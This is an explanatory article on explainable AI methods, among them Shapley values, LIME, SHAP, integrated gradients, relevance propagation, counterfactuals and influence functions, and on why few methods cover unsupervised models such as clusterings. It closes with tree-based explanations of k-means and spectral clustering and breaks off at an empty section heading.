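# Explaining supervised and unsupervised machine learning: why the methods are unevenly spread, and how to make them more stable, comparable and efficient

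## What does an explanation method need from a model?

A machine-learning model is a program whose rules come from data instead of a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to some goal. A large neural network has many millions of weights, and a person cannot learn from reading them why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do. Most of its methods were developed for models that learn from examples labelled with the correct answer. Far fewer exist for models that learn without answers, and what an explanation method needs from a model before it can start helps explain this imbalance.

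An accurate model can still need explaining. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier had used words including "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which nobody could have detected from the accuracy score alone.

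### Learning with and without labels

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct output, called the label. For example, a bank that wants to automate loan decisions can train a model using its files on past borrowers as inputs and their repayment records as labels. The trained model estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay.

Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. For example, a shop may want to group its customers by what they bought, with no record of which customer belongs to which group. A clustering algorithm such as k-means puts customers with similar purchases together and numbers the groups. If the shop wants to call one of them "young parents", someone there has to come up with the name. Other unsupervised models score how unusual an example is, or compress it into fewer numbers.

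Self-supervised learning is unsupervised training on a task that the data themselves provide. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, describe a simple case in which a network predicts a missing word from the words on either side of it. The original text contains the answer, so nobody needs to label anything. After training, people keep the vector of numbers that the network has learned for each word, since the predictions themselves are of little interest. Such a vector is a representation, and its axes usually have no names.

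### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Some models need no separate explanation. A linear model computes its output as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features (the individual quantities in the input), so a reader can see how much each feature adds. A reader can also follow the branches of a small decision tree. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call both models inherently interpretable, but warn that even a linear model becomes hard to read when its features are correlated, because a coefficient then no longer shows what its feature contributes.

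Other models can be given post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training. Most XAI methods are post-hoc. They leave the model unchanged, but Mumuni and Mumuni note that the explanation may not follow the real grounds of the prediction. Some post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs, while model-specific ones use the internals of one type of model.

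Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as one applicant's low score, while a global one describes the model's behaviour in general. Neither can simply replace the other. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature may matter a great deal across the whole model but hardly at all near one case, or the reverse.

### One number and a baseline

The most common form of local explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation gives sneezing and headache positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative weight.

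*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) starts all these methods from a model $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes an input and returns a single real number. An image classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand numbers, so the user first picks one, say the score for "cat", and explains that. Labels make this choice easy because each score belongs to a named class, but a clustering or a representation may not have a named number to pick.

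The method also needs something to compare the output with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from the everyday habit of blame: whoever blames an event on a cause has in mind how things would have gone without it. For a model, the baseline plays that part. It is a reference input, or an average, that represents the absence of information, such as an entirely black image. Many methods then aim for completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the output minus its baseline value:

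$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ the baseline and $\phi_i$ the attribution of feature $i$. Researchers who study Shapley values call this property "efficiency", which can be confused with computational efficiency.

Completeness fixes the total and leaves open how to divide it. Lloyd Shapley gave the best-known answer in 1953, for players who must share the winnings of a joint game. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in a subset $S$ have their real values and the rest sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

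$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. The sum is therefore the average contribution of feature $i$ over all orders in which the features can join.

Take $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$, with the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. There are four subsets:

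| Features at their real value | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 2 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1, 1) | 3 |

If $x_1$ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and $x_2$ then adds 1. If $x_2$ joins first, it adds nothing, and $x_1$ then adds 3. The averages are 2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, which sum to 3, as completeness requires.

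These values hold only for that baseline. If the baseline is $(1,0)$ instead, its output is already 2, so only 1 remains to explain, and all of it goes to $x_2$ because $x_1$ has not changed. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product $x_1x_2$. Both results are correct because they compare the same input with different baselines.

There is a strong case for Shapley's formula because it is the only division that satisfies completeness, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never changes the output, and, when two games are added together, gives each feature the sum of its shares in the two games. But the proof assumes that $v$ is given, so someone still has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

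### Changing the input and watching the output

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, works by perturbation. It breaks the input into recognisable pieces, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then switches off random selections of the pieces, runs the model on each altered version and records the outputs. LIME fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original and usually limiting the number of pieces the linear model may use. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

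LIME's result depends on how it weights the versions it tries. Suppose it tries all four on-off versions in the example above and halves a version's weight for each feature switched off. A linear fit with a constant term then gives 2.67 for $x_1$ and 0.67 for $x_2$. These and the constant, −0.44, add up to 2.89, but the model's output is 3.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one set of weights removes the discrepancy and makes the fit return the Shapley values, here 2.5 and 0.5. Kernel SHAP, one version of their method SHAP, uses these weights. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the output over values that the absent features might take. Its baseline is therefore the model's average output, the best guess for someone who knows none of the feature values.

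Both methods only need to run the model many times on altered inputs and get a number back each time, so the model's owner can keep the weights secret. But the number of feature subsets doubles with every extra feature, so exact Shapley values soon become too slow to compute.

### Following the slope

A neural network allows a shortcut, which is to use the gradient of an output. The gradient lists one slope for each input feature, showing how fast the output would change if that feature changed a little. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the gradient of one class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. The size of each slope sets the brightness of the corresponding pixel in a saliency map.

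However, slopes are not shares of the output. At $(1,1)$ the example function has slopes of 3 and 1, which sum to 4, but its output is 3. Arras and colleagues explain that for a picture of a car, the slopes show what would make the image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car. A gradient can even miss the feature that determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of a single input, $x$, that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit.

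Integrated gradients, the remedy of Sundararajan and colleagues, collects the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat case with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is a half and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets the full credit of 1. For $2x_1 + x_1x_2$, the slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line are $2+\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Their averages are 2.5 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods disagree, for example, when the function is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the input is $(1,3)$ and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients then assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and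 colleagues concede that a preference for either result is "somewhat subjective".

Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have gradients, and they need access to those gradients. A decision tree is unsuitable because its output changes in steps. These methods also need a specific output to differentiate, and Simonyan and colleagues remark that supervised training determines which one.

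### Sending the output backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output as well, and divides it up on the way back. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the model's output as an amount of "relevance". Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

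$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in the layer before, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between them. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs that contribute 4 and −1, a total of 3. The inputs then receive relevance 8 and −2, which sum to 6. The same rule applies layer by layer down to the pixels or words, and the total relevance at every layer equals the output. Practical versions add a small term to the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero.

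Bach and colleagues define LRP by its conservation requirement, so several rules for sharing out relevance qualify. All of them need the network's layers, weights and activations, and one output to start from. For a classifier, Arras and colleagues choose a class and set the starting relevance of every other class to zero. Because LRP uses the network's internals, it can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect.

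### Stand-ins, alternatives and training examples

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one and that people interpret in its place. A global surrogate, such as a small decision tree, is trained to reproduce the complex model's outputs on many inputs. LIME builds a local surrogate for a single case, and Lundberg and Lee describe any explanation of a prediction as itself a model. A surrogate needs only inputs and an output that a simple model can learn to predict. How far to trust it depends on how closely it matches the complex model.

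Counterfactual explanations drop the idea of contributions altogether. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, their method looks for a new input $x'$ (here the altered case, no longer a baseline) that brings the output close to a target $y'$ and stays close to the original input $x$. In effect it minimises

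$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

with a gradually increasing $\lambda$, so that hitting the target counts for more and more. The distance $d$ divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adds up the results, which tends to leave most features untouched.

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and race. The network would have predicted an average grade for one student if the student's exam score had been 34 instead of 39. For the Black students, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the model depended on race. A counterfactual reveals only some of a model's dependencies, so the model could still have depended on race even if no counterfactual had changed it. The method needs an output from the model,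 and the user has to supply a target for that output and a sensible measure of distance.

It is also possible to trace a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate which training examples were most responsible for it, without retraining the model each time. They calculate how the weights $\hat\theta$ would shift if one example counted slightly more:

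$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon_i} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i, \hat\theta)$$

$L$ is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, $\epsilon_i$ is the extra weight on example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A further step converts the shift in the model's weights into a change in the loss on the prediction under study. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means removing the example would probably lower the model's confidence in that prediction. Influence functions require the training data and the derivatives of the loss, and the loss in this formula contains the label $y_i$.

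### Four qualities of an explanation

Any of these methods will return an explanation for a suitable model, but the explanation may not be good. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Stability is how little an explanation changes when nothing relevant has changed. Comparability is whether we can evaluate explanations from different methods with the same test. Efficiency is how much computing time and how many model runs an explanation requires.

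## Why do most explanation methods assume labelled outputs?

Researchers who work on unsupervised models agree that explanation methods have mostly not covered these models. *Explainable clustering* (Dewoprabowo, Stefanus and Saptawijaya, 2025) reports that research has concentrated on supervised learning and cites four recent surveys of XAI that leave out methods for unsupervised models. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) reviewed work on feature attribution and influential training examples and found that it dealt "almost exclusively" with supervised models. *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) says that XAI has "largely neglected" unsupervised learning. The survey *Interpretable Clustering* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; final version in ACM Computing Surveys, 2026) describes the effort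 to explain clusterings as "still in its infancy".

All of these researchers were proposing or reviewing methods for unsupervised models, so they had a reason to stress how little existed. A count of explanation methods by type of learning would be better evidence, but a search found none. The closest is *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022). They searched twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. They sorted these papers by the model's task into classification (predicting a class), regression (predicting a number), policy learning (choosing actions) and "other". Clustering, anomaly detection and representation learning have no category of their own.

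This suggests that papers on those tasks were rare, since reviewers tend to name the categories they need most. But the review's framing also plays a part. Nauta and colleagues define the model to be explained as "predictive", and their search would miss papers that interpret a clustering without using their search terms in the title. A more recent catalogue, CISUC's *Navigate the XAI research landscape*, has 705 entries with columns for the application area, the data, the explained model, the type of explanation and the stakeholder, but none for the type of learning.

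Research on clustering has also developed different kinds of explanation. In the collection of Nauta and colleagues, feature importance is the most common type of explanation, and most methods explain single predictions. Dewoprabowo and colleagues find that clustering research mainly offers global explanations, which describe whole clusters, and that few of its methods are model-agnostic. Hu and colleagues regard algorithms that form readable clusters from the start as the core of the field. The biggest gap in clustering is therefore in post-hoc, local explanations.

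### Outputs without names

The best-argued cause is that the outputs of an unsupervised model often mean nothing to its user. Crabbé and van der Schaar begin with a supervised model that predicts the risk of dying from prostate cancer. Its two outputs are the probability of death with treatment and the probability without it. Because a doctor knows what these numbers mean, the doctor can ask which features raised either one, or which features determine the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

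Someone has to pick one output before an attribution method can start. For a classifier, such as the image classifier with a thousand classes, the usual choice is the correct class or the class with the highest predicted probability. A model that turns the patient's record into a representation also has several outputs, and a computer can calculate attributions for each of them. But the user does not know what each output measures, and so has no principled way to choose between them.

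A small example shows why picking an axis anyway is a bad idea. Let a representation have two axes, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a new representation:

$$h'_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h'_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

All distances between points stay the same, so an algorithm that groups points by distance forms the same groups with either representation. But at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, an explanation of $h_1$ assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while an explanation of $h'_1$ assigns about 0.71 to each. Nobody would rotate the axes of the cancer model this way, because the result would mix two probabilities that the doctor wants to keep separate.

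Methods that trace an output back to training examples have a related problem. Influence functions use a loss that contains the label, and Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that switching to a loss without one is usually not enough. Their example is an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns the input into a representation and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from it. People typically keep only the encoder after training, but the loss depends on both parts, so an influence score would partly describe the discarded decoder.

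The argument is convincing for representations, but it concerns named outputs, and a model can have these without labelled data. A network that learns to predict missing words has an output for every word in its vocabulary, and the user can choose one to explain. An anomaly detector typically returns a single score, which is easy to interpret as how unusual the input is. Dewoprabowo and colleagues cite two surveys on explaining anomaly detection, which is weak evidence that a meaningful score makes explanation easier. Clustering falls between these cases and representations, since a shop can ask why a customer is in cluster 3 even if nobody has named that cluster yet.

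The problem has at least a technical solution, even for representations. Crabbé and van der Schaar devised a wrapper that reduces a representation to one number, which existing attribution methods can then explain.

### No reference answer

Hu and colleagues argue that explanations of clusterings are hard to validate because there are no correct labels to compare them with. Researchers have to rely on internal consistency, statistical significance and whether the result makes sense to an expert in the subject. Spagnol and colleagues add that it is hard to define a "true" cluster. A shop might group its customers by what they buy or by how often they come, and either grouping could be useful.

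However, labels show whether the model is right, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Nauta and colleagues distinguish these two questions, and describe a family of tests in which researchers delete or mask features in the order the explanation ranks them and measure how the model's output changes. These tests do not use the correct label, so they could also work for an anomaly score. Supervised data do not normally include correct explanations either. A photograph may be labelled "cat", but the label does not specify which pixels a model should use to recognise the cat.

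Labels help people judge whether an explanation looks reasonable. For image classifiers, researchers often compare the highlighted region with a box that someone has drawn around the object. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, train a second model on the shuffled data and see whether the explanations change. Labels also define the model's task. The newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues was meant to tell Christianity from atheism, so its reliance on the word "Posting" was suspicious. If a clustering algorithm had split the same posts by that word, someone would have to decide what the groups were for before calling the split a mistake.

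The lack of labels is one cause, as researchers explicitly argue, but it explains less than it seems to. Dewoprabowo and colleagues complain that there is no agreed way to evaluate explanations of clusterings and that many researchers rely on subjective judgements. This problem is not limited to clustering, since a third of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' collection offered only anecdotal evidence for their explanations.

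### Models without layers or a function to query

Many unsupervised models are not neural networks. The k-means algorithm, for example, starts with $k$ centres and assigns each data point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until the groups settle. LRP works backwards through a network's layers, and k-means has none. Gradients do not help with the final assignment either, because the cluster number jumps from one value to another. Dewoprabowo and colleagues describe a method called neuralization, which rewrites k-means as an equivalent neural network so that LRP can be applied.

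Still, the lack of a network cannot be the whole cause. Decision trees have no layers or useful gradients, and there is a version of SHAP for models built from them. LIME and Kernel SHAP work without looking inside the model at all. With two centres, k-means even allows an exact explanation that anyone can calculate by hand. Suppose a shop has found these two groups:

| | Nappies per month | Wine per month |
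|---|---|---|
| Centre A | £12 | £10 |
| Centre B | £2 | £45 |
| New customer | £10 | £40 |

The squared distance from the customer to A is $2^2 + 30^2 = 904$, and the squared distance to B is $8^2 + 5^2 = 89$, so the customer belongs to B. The difference of 815 is the sum of the contributions from each feature. Nappies contribute $4 - 64 = -60$, which favours A, but wine contributes $900 - 25 = 875$, which is why the customer is in B.

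Dewoprabowo and colleagues say that k-means obscures which features matter most. This is fair when the data has hundreds of features and someone sees only the cluster number given to each point. The k-means formula is simple, so the difficulty comes from the number of features and centres.

Spagnol and colleagues identify a more serious obstacle. Most clustering algorithms are transductive, meaning they group the points they receive and cannot place a new point without starting again. LIME and SHAP therefore have no function $f$ to run on altered inputs. Adding an altered point to the data and repeating the clustering might shift the groups, making it hard to tell whether the point changed cluster because of its altered feature or because the groups had moved. The k-means algorithm avoids this problem because it can assign a new point to the cluster with the nearest centre.

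A common way to explain clusters without labels is to train a classifier to predict the cluster numbers and then apply LIME to the classifier. This turns the clusters into labels, which shows how strongly the available tools depend on labels. The classifier also adds a source of error. Dewoprabowo and colleagues warn that the explanation can be only as faithful to the clustering as the classifier is.

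The structure of classical clustering algorithms, then, does make them hard to explain, chiefly because there may be nothing to query. Autoencoders and other networks that learn without labels have layers and gradients, so structure does not account for the lack of methods for them. They are hard to explain because their outputs have no names.

### Demand for explanations of decisions

Another possible cause is that people mostly ask for explanations of decisions about individuals. When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant wants to know why, and the refusal is a single output with an obvious meaning. If laws, benchmarks and software packages focus on cases like this, researchers will develop methods for these cases first.

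This is plausible but remains a conjecture. Hu and colleagues mention regulation as a reason to explain clusterings, but they don't use it to account for why so few people have done so. Unsupervised models can also affect individuals. Dewoprabowo and colleagues describe health insurers that use clustering to look for false claims, where a patient may lose needed care because of a mistake. In an example from Spagnol and colleagues, a customer wants to know what to buy to join the group that receives premium offers. The patient and the customer would have as good a reason to ask for an explanation as the loan applicant. To show that demand caused the gap, someone would have to find out whether the law or the available software treats these two differently from the loan applicant.

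### What carries over to clustering

Hu and colleagues compare supervised XAI with interpretable clustering under six headings. In shortened form, their comparison is as follows:

| | Supervised models | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Explain how features lead to a labelled outcome | Find groups in unlabelled data and give understandable reasons for them |
| Timing | Readable models, or post-hoc explanations | Readable clustering algorithms, or explanations of finished clusters |
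| Access | Model-specific or model-agnostic | Readable algorithms are model-specific; explanations of finished clusters can use model-agnostic surrogates |
| Scope | The whole model or one prediction | A whole cluster or one member |
| Form | Trees, rules, prototypes, feature attributions, counterfactuals | Trees, rules, prototypes, geometric boundaries, descriptions suited to the data |
| Evaluation | Faithfulness, stability and simplicity, among others | Coverage, uniqueness, simplicity, few prototypes, intuitive boundaries |

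The distinctions of timing, access and scope also apply to unsupervised learning with little change. A decision tree can imitate a finished clustering just as it can imitate a classifier, and "Why is this customer in cluster 3?" is a request for a local explanation. Trees, rules and prototypes (typical examples that represent a group) also work in both fields.

The clustering column has no named counterpart to feature attributions or counterfactuals, although both exist for clustering. Spagnol and colleagues generate counterfactuals for k-means and for a density-based clustering algorithm. Dewoprabowo and colleagues list attribution methods for clustering that use LIME, LRP and a version of SHAP. Such explanations can carry over to clustering after some preparation, such as training a classifier or rewriting the model as a network, but their absence from the column reflects how marginal they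 have been in clustering research.

The more important difference is in the evaluation criteria. Coverage is the share of a cluster's members that fit its description, and uniqueness means that few points from other clusters also fit it. Suppose a cluster has 100 customers and its description is "over 40 with an income below £30,000". If 90 of them fit, coverage is good. If 80 customers in other clusters also fit, uniqueness is low.

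A description can do well on both criteria without being faithful to the algorithm. Suppose a shop clusters its customers by their purchases alone, and one cluster happens to contain all the customers under 30 and nobody else. "Under 30" then has perfect coverage and is unique to that cluster, even though the algorithm had no data on age. The description shows who is in the group, which may be all the shop wants to know, but not how the algorithm formed it.

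Hu and colleagues say that an explanation of clusters should show how they formed and what they mean. Coverage and uniqueness mainly serve the second aim. One partial substitute for faithfulness is to fit a tree to a finished clustering and measure how often the tree assigns points to the same clusters. But in this example, a tree that splits on age would also agree perfectly, so a match doesn't prove that the tree and the clustering method group points on the same basis.

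Stability has no named counterpart in unsupervised learning either, perhaps partly because it is harder to define there. The k-means algorithm can return different groups if it starts from different centres. An explanation that changes with the groups may still describe each result correctly, so a test of the explanation's stability would have to hold the clustering fixed.

### Older ways of reading unsupervised models

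The gap is arguably smaller than this suggests, because statisticians were interpreting unsupervised models long before the term XAI existed. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original features with a few new axes that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Each axis is a weighted sum of the features, and people read these weights, called loadings, much like the coefficients of a linear model. If an axis has loadings of 0.7 for nappies, 0.7 for baby food and 0.1 for wine, an analyst may well call it "shopping for a baby".

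Other models can be read in a similar way. A k-means centre is a list of average values, so it shows what a typical member of the group is like. Market researchers turn these lists into cluster profiles by comparing each group's averages with those of all customers. A topic model looks for words that tend to occur together in documents and lists the most probable words for each topic. Someone who sees "court", "judge" and "appeal" at the top of a list can guess that the topic is law.

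Whether these count as explanations depends on the definition. In their review, Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. Loadings and centres easily meet that definition, since they are the model's own numbers. The reviewers also accept linear regression, a supervised model, as an explanation of itself, so rejecting a readable unsupervised model would be inconsistent. They list PCA and visual cluster analysis among their types of explanation, though there these methods display what a predictive model has learned. A search for "explain" and "interpret" in recent conference titles would find little of this older practice.

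A cluster's centre describes its typical member without showing what sets the group apart. If every group in the shop spends about £50 a month on bread, bread will be prominent in all the centres but will hardly affect which group a customer belongs to. Dewoprabowo and colleagues criticise the common practice of plotting clusters on the first two PCA axes. Those axes capture the most variation, but that variation may not come from the features that separate the clusters. Reducing many dimensions to two can also make separate groups overlap or exaggerate the distance between them.

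PCA, k-means and topic models have long had usable global explanations, and counting these makes the gap between supervised and unsupervised learning much narrower. These explanations are less useful for single cases, such as when a customer asks why a shop put her in one group rather than another. They also do not extend to the representations of deep networks, whose axes are not weighted sums of the input features and so have no loadings to interpret.

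## How can a clustering be explained?

A shop that clusters its customers can now explain in several ways why it put a customer in one group rather than another. It can train a classifier to imitate the clustering and explain that classifier, or replace the clustering with a small decision tree. If it used k-means or a closely related method, it can rewrite the algorithm as a neural network and trace the customer's assignment back to her purchases. It can also give her examples, such as a change that would move her to another group or a few typical members of her own.

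### Explaining a classifier in place of the clustering

Training a classifier on the cluster numbers works with any clustering algorithm, including those that cannot place new points. *EXPLAIN-IT* (Morichetta, Casas and Mellia, 2020) tried this on 10,654 YouTube viewing sessions. Encryption hides the picture quality from a network operator, who sees only the size and timing of the data packets. The researchers described each session with 477 features of this traffic and hoped clustering would separate low, standard and high definition.

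They first divided the sessions into three clusters with a hierarchical algorithm, which starts with each session in its own cluster and repeatedly merges clusters. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, to predict each session's cluster. Finally, they ran LIME on the SVM, using 100 random variations of each session, and combined the results for each cluster. For one session, the most important conditions included sending more than 10,470 bytes in a particular one-second slot and receiving mostly packets longer than 1,380 bytes.

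The SVM reproduced the clustering well. On sessions it had not trained on, its F-score was close to or above 90% for all three clusters. The F-score combines the share of assignments to a cluster that are correct with the share of the cluster's members that the SVM finds. But as with the tree that split customers by age, a good match does not prove that the SVM relies on the same features as the clustering. If two features always rise and fall together, the SVM may use only one of them.

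Morichetta and colleagues acknowledge that the SVM adds its own bias and that LIME's random variations may not make sense as viewing sessions. The clusters also had little to do with picture quality. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the true quality levels was only 0.10, where 1 means the two groupings are identical and around 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce.

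### Replacing the clustering with a tree

A shop can explain a clustering of its customers with a decision tree whose leaves are the clusters, rather than imitating the clustering with another complex model. Each split checks one feature against one threshold, such as whether a customer spends more than £20 a month on wine. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Moshkovitz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), an algorithm that builds such a tree from a finished clustering.

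IMM starts with all the points and all the cluster centres together. It considers every cut, meaning a feature and a threshold, that separates at least two centres. For each cut, it counts the mistakes, which are points separated from their own centre. It makes the cut with the fewest mistakes and repeats this on both sides until every leaf contains exactly one centre.

For example, let cluster A consist of the points (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3), with its centre at (1,1), and cluster B of (5,5), (2,5) and (5,2), with its centre at (4,4). The k-means cost is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters, here 24. No other division into two groups has a lower cost, but no single cut produces this one:

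| Cut | Mistakes | Cost of the new groups |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 1.5$ | (3,0) | 29.25 |
| $x_1 \le 2.5$ | (3,0) and (2,5) | 30.67 |
| $x_1 \le 3.5$ | (2,5) | 29.25 |

Cuts on $x_2$ give the same costs. IMM picks one of the cuts that make a single mistake, and the cost rises by a factor of 29.25/24, or about 1.22. The price of explainability is the largest value this factor can take across all data sets, using the best possible tree for each.

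The tree explains its own groups perfectly, because it defines them. But the first cut moves the customer at (3,0) from A to B. If the shop adopts the tree as its new clustering, she changes group. If it keeps the old clustering and uses the tree only to explain it, the explanation is wrong for her.

Researchers have worked out how high the price can get as the number of clusters $k$ grows. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, analysed an algorithm that chooses cuts at random. They also studied k-medians, a version of the problem that adds up distances instead of squared distances. Their limit for k-medians is

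$$1 + H_{k-1}, \qquad H_{k-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}$$

For ten clusters, this means that the random cuts cost on average at most 3.83 times as much as the original clustering. The known limits are as follows, where "order $k$" means a constant times $k$:

| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, Moshkovitz and colleagues | order $k$ | order $k^2$ |
| Upper limit, Gupta and colleagues | $1 + H_{k-1}$ | order $k \ln\ln k$ |
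| Price that some data sets force on any tree | about $\ln k$ | order $k$ |

The limits do not depend on the number of points or features. They cover the worst possible data, and on an ordinary data set the tree's error may be close to that of the best unrestricted clustering. But for k-means, the worst-case ratio of these errors grows at least in proportion to the number of clusters, so a tree that works for three clusters may do badly with thirty.

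Adding leaves can reduce the clustering quality lost by using a tree. *ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) starts from an IMM tree and keeps splitting it, so several leaves may belong to the same cluster. In the example, a third leaf is enough to recover the original clusters. Points with $x_1 \le 1.5$ go to A, as do the remaining points with $x_2 \le 1.5$, and the others go to B. However, each added leaf makes the description longer and harder to read.

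### Trees without centres

IMM needs centres to count mistakes, but many clusterings have none. Spectral clustering, for example, links nearby points and looks for groups with few links between them. It can find two interlocking crescents, which k-means would cut in the wrong places. CART, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees, can fit a tree to such groups if the cluster numbers are used as labels. But Moshkovitz and colleagues showed that popular tree-learning algorithms can produce clusterings with an arbitrarily high cost. In *SPEX*, Argov and Wagner (2025) attribute CART's fault to its objective, which favours separating points from different clusters but doesn't penalise splitting a cluster.

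Their own method, SpEx, builds that penalty in. It links every pair of points in the same cluster and scores a group of points $S$ by

$$\psi(S) = \frac{\text{links between } S \text{ and the other points}}{\text{link ends in } S}$$

SpEx then makes the cuts that minimise the sum of these scores over all leaves. In the six-point example, each cluster has three links. The cut at $x_1 \le 1.5$ breaks two links, with four link ends on the left and eight on the right, so the sum is $2/4 + 2/8 = 0.75$. The cut at 2.5 breaks four links and gives $4/6 + 4/6 = 1.33$. SpEx therefore avoids the middle cut, as IMM does, but without using the centres. A variant skips the original clustering and links each point to its nearest neighbours instead.

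Argov and Wagner tested SpEx on eight public data sets with known classes. The table shows the adjusted Rand index between those classes and each of three groupings: a spectral clustering, a SpEx tree fitted to that clustering, and a CART tree fitted to it.

| Data set | Points | Features | Spectral clustering | SpEx tree | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli (proteins) | 336 | 7 | 0.711 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
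| Beans | 13,611 | 16 | 0.586 | 0.564 | 0.542 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 512 | 0.712 | 0.320 | 0.036 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 512 | 0.745 | 0.217 | 0.027 |

Both trees keep most of the clustering's structure on the small tables. On the image sets, SpEx does far better than CART but still loses more than half of it. Its tree for MNIST has an index of only 0.282 with the clustering it is supposed to explain. SpEx also has no general advantage when the clustering comes from k-means, where Argov and Wagner concede that EMN, an improved version of IMM, is generally better.

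The image results are also weak as explanations because the 512 features are the unnamed axes of a neural network's representation. A reader would learn nothing from a rule such as "axis 217 is below 0.3", even if the tree fitted perfectly. Argov and Wagner mention trees that split on weighted sums of features, which can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but the rules in those trees are harder to read. Tree-based explanations suit data with a modest number of named features.

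### Rewriting k-means as a neural network

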